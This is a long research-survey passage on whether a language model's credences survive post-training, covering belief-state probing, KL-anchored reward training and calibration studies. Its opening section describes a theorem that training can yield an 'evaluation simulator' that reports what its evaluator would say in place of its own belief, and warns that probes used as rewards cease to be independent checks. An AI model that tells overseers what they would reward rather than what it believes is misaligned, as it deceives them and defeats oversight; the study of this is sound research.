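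In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults in some harder code. A model that reports what it believes about the code and a model that predicts what the engineer would say give identical answers throughout training and differ only on the harder code. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator. Their main theorem is that when an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of the models that are fully capable on the training data over the others may produce an evaluation simulator. They also prove a stronger result for an evaluator who does make mistakes in training. If the model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every fully capable model will be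 an evaluation simulator.

The proofs assume that the feedback depends only on the model's behaviour and on things the evaluator can observe, that the model and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and that the model is never wrong about its own inputs. "Fully capable" is also a demanding idealisation, since it means choosing the best available policy under every relevant change of circumstances. The main theorem establishes the risk of an evaluation simulator but not its likelihood, and real training methods may favour one kind of model over the other.

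The theorem also concerns plain answers, not degrees of confidence. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the model considers most probable. "Seven" is therefore an honest answer about the bridge whether the model's credence is 0.7 or 0.89, so the definition doesn't cover exaggerated confidence. They note that questions about credences would need a different definition. Under such a definition, raters who reliably reward firmness would be much like an evaluator who makes mistakes in a learnable pattern. By analogy, a capable enough model would learn to report the confidence that they reward, though nobody has yet proved this.

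This formal setting assumes that the model has its own beliefs, which an evaluation simulator keeps while answering in someone else's terms. The result therefore cannot show that a real network that gives the rewarded answers has a different estimate internally. It also does not rule out feedback that uses a model's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. Sutradhar and Roger's experience is a reason for caution about such feedback, since a probe that supplies the reward during training is no longer an independent check on the trained model. Developers who try this approach would benefit from keeping some probes and steering tests out of training.

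## Experiments in which the model's belief state is known exactly

A probe reading of 0.7 for the seven arches is hard to check, because nobody knows what estimate an ideal reader of the same patchy evidence would have. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating text from a random process they designed. They can then calculate what an ideal predictor would believe after every token, look for that belief inside a network, and measure what post-training does to it.

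### Beliefs about a hidden process

A hidden Markov process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens, and the observer's belief state is the set of probabilities of the hidden states, calculated from the tokens so far using Bayes' rule. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1.

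Suppose someone starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle and sees a 1. Either the process was at its fixed 1 (probability 1/3), or it was at its random step and produced a 1 (probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The first explanation is therefore twice as likely. If the next digit is 0, the two explanations become equally likely. The process is then about to emit either its fixed 1 or its fixed 0, so the reader should give each digit a probability of one half.

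A reader who sees 01 should also give each digit a probability of one half, but here the reason is that the random step must come next. The two belief states still differ, because the digit after next is certainly 0 after 01 but is 1 with probability 3/4 after 10. Someone who kept only the next-token probabilities would lose information that they need one step later.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from such processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations, including distinctions that don't affect next-token probabilities. One process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the exact belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The probe could recover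 this process's belief states only from the activations of all the layers together, so a search of one layer would have missed them.

Large models form such states without special training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Daniel Balcells and colleagues gave six open models streams of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models learned the patterns from the prompt alone, and at the best layers, probes recovered the belief states with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced an internal belief state with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to those the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. These states therefore have something like the functional role of a credence, since new tokens change them as evidence should, and changing them changes the model's predictions.

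### A reward that ignores part of the belief

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, used hidden Markov processes to study what post-training does to information that doesn't help a model earn reward. In their main artificial world, the hidden state consists of a task variable and an independent nuisance variable, each with three possible values. If the six tokens are written as A, a, B, b, C and c, the task variable mostly determines the letter, and the nuisance variable influences whether it is a capital.

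At a query marker, the model chooses a token and receives a reward of 1 if the letter matches the current task variable, whether or not the letter is capitalized. A model trained to predict the stream has to track both the task variable and the variable that determines capitalization, but a model trained only to earn the reward could stop tracking capitalization.

The belief about the nuisance variable has two components: a visible one that changes the next-token prediction, and one that Li and colleagues call next-token-invisible, which affects only predictions of later tokens. One value of the variable produces a capital letter 95% of the time, another produces a small letter 95% of the time, and the third produces either with equal probability. Certainty about the third value and an even split between the first two both imply a capital half the time, so the difference between these two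 beliefs lies in the invisible component.

For each post-trained network, they measured three things as ratios to the base model:

- representation, which is how well a newly fitted linear probe recovers the exact belief about the nuisance variable;
- use, which is how much the model's choice at the query changes between twin texts that have the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols;
- share of variance, which is how much of the variation in the activations lies along the directions that carry this belief.

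Information is erased if the model represents it less well after post-training. It is rerouted if the model represents it as well as before but uses it less, and rescaled if representation and use both hold steady but the information accounts for a smaller share of the variance.

The twin texts matter because they test, without a probe, whether a model uses its belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) shows why such a test is useful. After the models were fine-tuned to choose flights for a user, probes could read a belief about the user's preferences from their activations. But errors in that belief did not predict errors in the choice of flight, and the probes could not show whether the belief influenced the choice at all.

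### What an anchor protects

Anchored reward training maximises the average reward minus β times the anchor's penalty, so a larger β makes a stronger anchor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best possible result of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means that one divides the products by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the first two get a reward of 1, the third gets 0, and β is 0.5. The factor for the first two is exp(2), or 7.39, so the products are 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60. Dividing by their total of 3.56 gives new probabilities of 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17.

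For every β above zero, the first two answers keep their ratio of 3 to 1, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. With β at 0.1, the third answer's probability would fall almost to zero, and the first two would end at 0.75 and 0.25.

In the main world, this means a model that gave A three times the probability of a in some context should still choose A three times as often as a after anchored training. To do that in every context, it has to keep using its belief about the nuisance variable. The anchor does not protect the invisible component, because that component never affected the old next-token probabilities.

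The KL penalty also doesn't protect a level of confidence when the reward favours a different one. Suppose the old model said "probably seven" with a probability of 0.6 and "certainly seven" with a probability of 0.2, and raters' preference for firmness gives the second answer an extra reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the second answer goes from a third as likely as the first to about two and a half times as likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that ordinary differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

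The same arithmetic can produce the change in the bridge example. If the reward for affirming the seven arches is 0.635 higher than the reward for denying them, then at β = 0.5 the log-odds rise by 1.27, which takes the probability from 0.7 to 0.89. The old figure disappears from the answers even though the anchor is working as designed. Such a reward is realistic, as *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one.

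Even a reward for correctness alone can make answers look more certain than the belief behind them. If the model's credence in seven arches is 0.7, its expected reward is 0.7 for affirming them and 0.3 for denying them. With β at 0.04, that difference adds 10 to the log-odds of affirming them, and the model should do so more than 99.99% of the time. This policy is sensible when a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes the related point that such rewards do not penalise guessing and often harm calibration. A near-certain choice of answer is therefore compatible with a credence of 0.7, and finding out more requires asking for a probability or offering a bet.

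Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't make post-training a rational change of belief about the bridge, because the "evidence" is about which outputs the raters want and has no bearing on how many arches it had.

### What happened in the trained networks

Li and colleagues pretrained small transformers until their predictions were almost perfect, then post-trained them for 5,000 steps by various methods. The table shows results from the main world, where 1 means no change from the base model. The last row comes from a much longer run.

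| Post-training | Visible component represented | Invisible component represented | Use by the decision | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, strong anchor (β = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reward or preference training, weak anchor | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reward, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised, on a demonstrator's answers | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
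| Supervised, 50,000 steps with heavy weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Supervised training gives the clearest case of rerouting. The demonstrator always knew the right letter and always wrote it the same way, so the network could copy those answers only if its belief about the nuisance variable stopped affecting its choices. Use of that belief fell to 0.15, while the visible component stayed at 0.98. When the same network predicted the next token of the stream, its response to the twin texts was still 0.56 times the base model's.

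Use does not fall simply because a network gets better at its task. The supervised network and the one with the strong anchor earned almost the same average reward, 0.693 and 0.691, yet use was 0.15 in the first and 1.00 in the second. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network chooses among equally good answers, which depends on the model's old preferences when there is an anchor and on whoever wrote the examples in supervised training. By analogy, example answers that sound equally firm about everything could teach an assistant to choose its wording without using its own uncertainty, while leaving that uncertainty in the network.

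Without an anchor, reward training made the small transformers settle on one token for each letter, whatever the context. This surprised Li and colleagues, who had recorded a prediction that it would exaggerate the old preferences. In a repeat of the experiment, the chosen token depended almost entirely on the pretrained network and hardly at all on chance during post-training. But it matched the token the network had preferred on average in only five of nine cases, so the new behaviour was a poor guide to the old preference.

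Under GRPO, a common method of reward training, the model switched between keeping and losing its old preferences at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. Many current recipes use no anchor. *DAPO* (2025), for example, drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. A very small β may not keep the model close to its base either, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the network cannot represent the ideal compromise between reward and closeness to the base model, a weak anchor lets even a slight advantage in reward outweigh closeness.

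Erasure required strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless training counteracts it. In the supervised network, the invisible component fell to 0.69 of its original level after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. An anchored network with the same weight decay kept 0.99 of the visible component and 0.64 of the invisible one. Each of these long runs used a single pretrained network, so the exact figures are less certain than the others. But they do show that information was not erased within the usual 5,000 steps merely because the reward did not depend on it.

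Pretraining on prediction may explain why so much information about the belief state remains after post-training. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks that learned from reward alone. During training, their internal states came to carry more information about variables that mattered for the reward and less about other variables.

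Li and colleagues also tested recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running state forward. After supervised training, about half of the invisible component was still readable from that state, but the network used it in updating at only 1% of its original level.

In a different world, the nuisance variable was needed to work out the task variable later. For example, if both variables are 0 or 1 and each token shows whether they are equal, someone who knows only the nuisance variable can work out the task variable from the next token. In that world, the recurrent networks kept using the nuisance belief under every training method. The credence about the arches might be protected in a similar way if users often rewarded correct answers to questions that depend on it, such as how much stone the builders needed.

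### Why shrinking variance does not show lost information

In almost every run, the share of variance that carried the nuisance belief fell, sometimes by a factor of a thousand. Researchers who compare models before and after post-training often measure changes of this kind, and might easily describe them as forgetting.

Suppose a network stores the log-odds for the seven arches as 0.85. If training divides the stored number by 10, and the next layer multiplies it by 10 before using it, the variance along that direction falls a hundredfold and every answer stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that, more generally, one can transform a layer's activations in any reversible way and undo the transformation in the next step. This can give the variance almost any pattern without changing the network's behaviour or the readable information. When they did this to a trained network, its share of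 variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, with no effect on the probe or on the response to twins.

Post-training produced the same combination by itself. The share of variance fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and 153 of those runs kept at least 90% of the representation.

The choice of probe can hide a signal that has shrunk. Researchers often penalise large weights to stop a probe from fitting noise, but a probe needs large weights to read a shrunken signal. In one test on such a signal, an unpenalised probe scored an R² of 0.954 and a penalised probe scored 0.139. A probe can also fail because the signal has moved. Under a weak anchor, the directions that carried the nuisance belief rotated by 20 to 77 degrees, so a probe fitted to the base model failed even though a new one worked.

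Shrinkage does slow later learning. Li and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear readout to answer questions about the nuisance variable. The readout learned the task in 154 to 244 steps on the base model and 233 to 432 steps after anchored training, but not within 2,000 steps after supervised training. A network that still encoded the belief with an R² of 0.93 could be as slow as one that had never been trained. This weakens the relearning test for a hidden credence, because a lack of savings, which would normally suggest that nothing remains, could also mean that the old information is too faint for a short round of training to pick up. The result applies less directly to retraining all the weights, which can amplify a faint signal as well as read it.

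### The same tests in Qwen models

Li and colleagues then tested three pairs of released base and post-trained models from the Qwen family, with up to 4 billion parameters, on streams from hidden Markov processes, as Balcells and colleagues had done. The best probe scores for the belief state differed by at most 0.05 within a pair. For the invisible component they differed by at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective number of directions over which the activations spread fell by 12 to 19% in the later layers, and the invisible component's share of variance rose. Someone who looked only at the narrower spread might have concluded that the models had lost information about the process.

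These comparisons used whatever post-training the developers had applied. To control the post-training, Li and colleagues ran their own reward training on two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The prompts contained streams of six letters in three classes of two, and the reward depended only on the class of the letter the model chose. With β at 0.3 or more, preferences between letters in the same class returned to the base model's within 1,000 steps. With β at 0.04, these preferences first became six to nine times too strong, measured in log-odds. In the one run that the researchers continued, the preferences returned to the base model's by step 10,000.

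Without an anchor, the preferences became ten to twenty times too strong and stayed that way. A model that had favoured one of two letters by 0.6 to 0.4 would favour it by 0.998 to 0.002 after a fifteenfold increase. The opposite happened in the small transformers, where the context stopped influencing the choice. Li and colleagues do not know why the two kinds of model differ. In every Qwen run, probes could still read both components.

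Nothing in the reward favoured the exaggeration, since either letter in a class earned the same amount. So if a post-trained model sounds surer than its base model, raters did not necessarily prefer firm answers. Training without an anchor might have amplified a tendency the base model already had. However, a preference between two letters is not a report of confidence, and whether answers about bridges behave the same way has not been tested.

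### Which fates a credence survives

If post-training has erased a credence, it does not survive on any criterion. The network no longer contains a state that could satisfy either the presence version or the role version of the representational criterion, and the model's present dispositions cannot depend on information that the network has lost.

A rescaled credence survives on every criterion. If the network stores its estimate for the arches in a smaller signal after post-training and later layers compensate, the model's reports, bets and inferences stay exactly the same. A dispositionalist has no reason to look at the signal's size, and a representationalist should interpret that size by how the network uses the signal.

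The criteria give different results when a belief is rerouted. On the presence version, the visible component of the nuisance belief survived supervised training almost completely. On the dispositional criterion, the result depends on which responses count, because the network's decisions hardly responded to the belief any more, but its predictions still did, at 0.56 of the original level. For an assistant that mostly makes decisions and answers questions, this looks like the credence that appears only on the guidebook page, a remnant of the old pattern rather than the model's present opinion.

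The role version does not give a single answer either, because the state partly plays the role of a belief for one output and barely plays it for the other. The old credence survives if a belief only has to keep responding to evidence and changing some inference, but it mostly does not survive if a belief has to guide the model's choices. I don't expect a more precise definition of functional role to settle this, because the network contains one process that uses the belief and another that barely uses it. The recurrent network is a simpler case. Half of the invisible component was readable there, but almost nothing used it. This makes it close to the engineer's unread list, so the role version should count that part of the belief as gone.

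### From letter streams to opinions about the world

The exact calculations are possible only because the worlds are small. Decisions in them take one step, and the model's choice does not become part of the text it reads next, whereas an assistant writing an answer reads its own earlier words. Li and colleagues also count information as lost if a linear probe cannot read it, so some of what they call erased might survive in a more complicated encoding.

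There is less evidence that models represent belief states for ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a network may represent them when a hidden process generates its whole language, but not when it models natural language. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found 13 candidates. For five of these, the combined state predicted the next token better than any single feature did in at least one test. Only one of the five also had good support from steering, and it seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and a belief about grammatical person is very different from an opinion about medieval history.

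The belief states in these experiments are also momentary. The network computes them from the prompt, whereas the credence about the arches is a standing one that came from the training data. The ability to form a belief from a prompt survived in the Qwen models. If a standing credence is a mechanism that produces the right estimate when the subject comes up, it is fairly similar to that ability, but a particular fact about one bridge could be much easier to overwrite than a general ability to track a process.

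Finally, the rewards did not depend on the nuisance belief, whereas raters who like firm answers penalise a model for expressing a credence of 0.7. That penalty may affect the state behind the answer differently. Researchers could test this in the same artificial worlds by rewarding a model for reporting 0.89 whenever the exact belief is 0.7, and then checking which figure its other predictions are based on.

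## What survives post-training in released language models

Released models have no exact belief state to compare with, so researchers usually test their calibration before and after post-training, on thousands of questions with known answers. Their standard measure is expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps:

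error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 60 answers out of 100 have a confidence of 0.9 and 42 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 22 of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

This figure describes a set of answers, so two models with the same error can still differ on the seven arches. The comparison also requires access to a model from before and after post-training, so nearly all the evidence comes from open families such as Llama, Qwen and Olmo, whose models are weaker than the best current systems.

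### One temperature for every question

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on questions they found difficult. A version trained by reward to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely restored its calibration on all three evaluations tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a similar decline, from a well-calibrated base model to a less well-calibrated assistant.

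With two options, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. So if post-training took the 0.7 for the seven arches to 0.89 by multiplying its log-odds by 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 brings back 0.7. The same setting works for every other statement. A base probability of 0.9 rises to 0.996 and comes back, and 0.5 never moves. (This changes the scale of the outputs, which is different from the shrinking of an internal signal that Li, Zheng and colleagues called rescaling.)

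If this were all that post-training did, the model would still be surer of the same statements than of others, and a dispositionalist could count that ordering as a surviving part of the old pattern. But the ordering doesn't establish that the credence of 0.7 survived. The temperature was 1 both before and after post-training, so the sharpening comes from the weights. Raising the temperature compensates for that sharpening rather than removing a mask, even though it leaves the weights alone. Temperature also acts only after the network has finished its computation, so raising it doesn't show whether the network combined its estimates as if the arches had a probability of 0.7 or of 0.89.

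A single temperature cannot correct a distortion that varies by topic. Suppose post-training multiplies log-odds by 2.5 for history but only by 1.25 for medicine. A base probability of 0.7 for a medical statement then becomes 0.74, and a temperature of 2.5, which would correct the history answers, lowers it to 0.60. Any temperature between 1.25 and 2.5 would leave the history answers overconfident and the medical answers underconfident.

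A constant shift in log-odds is harder to correct. A fixed extra reward for affirming a statement can add 1.27 to its log-odds. This also raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.89, and the temperature of 2.5 brings it back to 0.7. But if the base model gave a statement 0.3, the same shift raises it to 0.60, and that temperature lowers it only to 0.54. No temperature could return it to 0.3, because dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of the log-odds.

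Later researchers used more than one temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted one for every token, because the distortion after reward training varies. Their method improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods. Kadavath and colleagues had already warned that heavier reward training might cause distortions that no temperature can fix.

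Raising the temperature may not restore a model's hedged wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes models that still preferred firm expressions to hedges at the highest available temperature. One reward model scored plain answers at 4.03, answers with a marker of certainty at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86. A model's probabilities can therefore return roughly to their old values while its habit of saying "probably" does not. On a dispositional account, that habit is part of having a middling credence.

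### Which kinds of training change confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose an explanation for when calibration should break. They asked each model every question 50 times at temperature 1, had another model group the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

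Prediction training reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct continuation. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of two-answer questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce that to 0.673. Training that keeps lowering the loss should make this correction, provided the model can tell from the question how likely it is to end up giving each answer. Supervised post-training on example replies uses the same loss. Reward training and preference training, which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, don't use this loss and have no built-in tendency to correct the overconfidence.

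Nakkiran and colleagues checked the proviso by training small adapters to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models were better calibrated where this was easy for the adapters to learn. This suggests that before a base model writes anything, it has some information about how likely it is to answer "seven". That should interest a representationalist, but the information is about the model's own output and need not be an estimate of the bridge.

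In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised training were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for a Qwen model when all the methods used identical data. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that models were much better calibrated after supervised training than after reward training, even on unfamiliar kinds of data.

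*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows a Llama-based family through supervised training, preference training and finally training that rewards answers a program verifies as correct. Confident errors reached 3.83% after the last stage, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after preference training. So confidence can rise even when the reward depends on correctness and no rater judges tone.

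However, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that every post-training stage they examined in the Olmo 2 family, including the supervised one, made calibration worse. This is consistent with the explanation, which predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data. But it means that knowing the training method isn't enough to tell whether a model's confidence has changed.

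A model can lose calibration without post-training. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason step by step about mathematical problems, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it only slightly more often than the others. The weights had not changed, so this loss of calibration cannot mean that the models had lost a credence.

### Before, during and after reasoning

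Conclusions about a post-trained model can reverse depending on when its confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematical problems. The first learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, the second from rewards for correct answers, and the third by distillation, in which the stronger model supplied target probabilities for each token of the learner's own attempts. They measured confidence by how concentrated the probabilities of the most likely next tokens were.

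The first test measured how well the model's confidence before any reasoning separated problems it would solve from those it would not. The score is the chance that a solved problem has higher confidence than an unsolved one, so guessing gives 0.5. The second test used confidence after the reasoning, and compared a majority vote over all the sampled solutions with a vote over the most confident tenth.

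| Version | Separation before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reward | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reward-trained model had the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best one afterwards. The distilled model showed nearly the opposite pattern, and late in a solution it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The supervised model had the most useful signal during reasoning. Cutting off unpromising solutions to save 70% of the tokens raised its accuracy on one set of competition problems from 18.8% to 26.9%.

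The reward-trained model's score of 0.320 is far below 0.5, which means that it was usually more confident about the problems it would fail. Reversing the signal would give a score of 0.68, better than any of the four models. The information was therefore available before reasoning began, but it had the wrong sign for a measure of confidence. A representationalist would have to find out how the network uses the signal before calling it a belief that a problem is easy.

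All four versions had already gone through ordinary post-training, and the study covers one model family and one subject. It also measures how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, which is not quite calibration. Still, it is a good reason for an elicitation condition to specify the point in the answer at which confidence is measured. The condition may also need to specify the answer's apparent source. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

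### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Post-training can make a model overconfident, but further training can also make it state its confidence accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a question and then give a confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the Brier score with a point taken off for wrong answers, so the expected reward is still highest when p matches the model's credence.

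Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 after this training, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors made with strong overconfidence fell from 89% to 4%.

Guo and colleagues think the training sharpened a structure the model already had. The model's token probabilities changed mostly at the digits of the confidence score, and the overall geometry of its activations stayed much the same across layers. In the final layer, the activations at the confidence score became more neatly ordered from low to high. Lin, Hilton and Evans had drawn a similar conclusion about GPT-3, whose trained statements of confidence seemed to depend on representations of uncertainty from its original training.

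The new order in the final layer is weak evidence by itself, since training on confidence scores could have created it. The stable geometry and the GPT-3 result make it more plausible that the model already had information about how reliable its answers were but made little use of it when stating its confidence. If so, that information can count as a surviving estimate under the presence version. Under the dispositional criterion, the model's disposition to report moderate confidence is new, even if the model learned it from information it already had.

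### Using the base model to correct its successor

Developers who still have the base model can use it to recalibrate the assistant without knowing the right answers. In the simpler of two methods that Tan and colleagues tried, the assistant writes an answer, and the confidence in that answer is the average probability that the base model assigns to its tokens, given the question. On the TriviaQA trivia benchmark, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.173 to 0.031.

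The other method needs the base model's main network only during preparation. Tan and colleagues fitted a linear map that turns the assistant's final-layer activations h into an estimate of the base model's activations for the same text:

estimated base activations = W × h + b

They then passed the estimate through the base model's output layer. The error on TriviaQA was 0.039, almost as low, and the map also worked on questions not used to fit it. Both methods left a lot of overconfidence on harder material. On questions from the SQuAD benchmark, the error fell from 0.526 to 0.296 with the base model and to 0.313 with the map.

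A representationalist could take the second result as a sign that the base model's confidence is still present in its successor. But W has millions of adjustable numbers, one for every pair of activations, and may reconstruct the base model's confidence from other features of the text. A useful control would fit a similar map to an equally capable model with a different origin. If that worked equally well, the result would be little evidence of what this assistant had retained.

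In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the output layer to the activations at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, before and after post-training, and compared the resulting probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions. When both versions chose the same answer, their probabilities were similar across the layers, although the post-trained version's final confidence was higher. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged suddenly in the middle of the network. The paper calls the first pattern confidence drift and the second process drift.

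The bridge example would be a case of confidence drift, because both versions of the model favour seven arches. The finding therefore fits a network that still computes something like the old estimate and exaggerates it near the end, in which case the credence survives on the role version. But this evidence is only suggestive. Reading early layers through the output layer may reveal little about the answer in either model, so the two can look alike without sharing an estimate. The researchers also did not change anything inside the network to test whether its other conclusions followed the lower figure or the higher one.

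### Truth directions that still work

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* includes experiments that do change the network. In it, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, supervised and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the main tests on Mistral models. To find a truth direction, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

The base model's direction also worked in the models post-trained from it. As a probe of the fully post-trained Llama, it classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a direction fitted to the post-trained model itself. Across six subjects, the two differed by less than four percentage points. They also steered the model about equally well. On statements about cities, pushing along the base direction shifted the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE" by 0.90 of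 the largest possible shift, compared with 0.88 for the model's own direction.

Du and colleagues also copied individual activations from the base model into the post-trained one, much like the test for descent described earlier. This almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

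Directions do not always transfer from a base model to its post-trained version. Removing the post-trained Llama's own direction for refusing harmful requests cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95%. The similarity of the truth directions is therefore good evidence that later layers still use the base model's format for truth.

This is much weaker evidence about whether a credence of 0.7 survives, because the statements were plainly true or false, and a network can keep a format while changing the values it stores, as the implanted facts of Slocum and colleagues show. Du and colleagues also examined confidence separately, through entropy neurons. These last-layer neurons have large weights but barely change which token the model ranks highest, and they work rather like a temperature setting. If post-training had raised confidence through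 them, they should have differed between versions, but the base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence, and leave its cause open.

### How an answer begins

Part of the difference between a base model and its post-trained version may lie in how they begin an answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared each reward-trained model's next-token probabilities with those of its base version at every position in the reward-trained model's solutions to mathematical problems. The probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that, given the same preceding text.

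Supplying the right opening was enough to close most of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reward-trained version. On one benchmark, the base model Olmo-3-7B solved 78% of the problems when made to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", compared with 42% without help and 75% for the reward-trained version. Reward training had raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

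This finding concerns reasoning rather than confidence, and the models had learned from rewards for correct answers without any human raters. But it helps dispositionalists distinguish a model's tendency to continue a given text in a certain way, which can survive almost intact, from its tendency to produce that text, which can change. If an assistant's firmness worked like this, it would come mostly from openings such as "Definitely", and the probability of "seven" after a neutral opening would be close to the base model's. Researchers could test this by giving the base model and the assistant the same first few words. A short answer is a harder case, because "seven" may itself be one of the first two tokens.

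### Whether a recovered number is the model's own

Many of these methods let an outsider obtain a moderate figure from a confident model. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 turns 0.89 into 0.7 for both the post-trained model and the model trained from scratch. The result is evidence of the post-trained model's earlier credence only for someone who already knows that it came from the base model and that training multiplied its log-odds.

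Luo and colleagues (2025) showed that, in such a correction, the ranking of answers by confidence and the scale of that confidence can come from different models. They fitted a temperature by comparing an assistant with a base model, using only questions on which the two chose the same answer. Disagreements can distort the fit, because if the base model gives the assistant's choice a probability below 25% on a four-option question, the best temperature is infinite. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model, the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. GPT-4o's own outputs still determined which answers were more certain than others. Gemma supplied only the scale, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o had Gemma's credences.

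As with a stored magnitude, the lower figure is the model's own only if something in the model treats its estimate as 0.7. Calibration doesn't establish this, because a calibrated number need not depend on what the model knows. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from the original training of several models, focusing on questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Methods that scored very well overall did worse on these questions. For one model, confidence based on the agreement between its answers scored 0.886 overall, close to the 0.890 of a method trained on the checkpoints being tested, but on the contrasting questions it scored 0.760 against 0.825. A method can do well overall by detecting how hard a question is, which stays the same when the model learns the answer.

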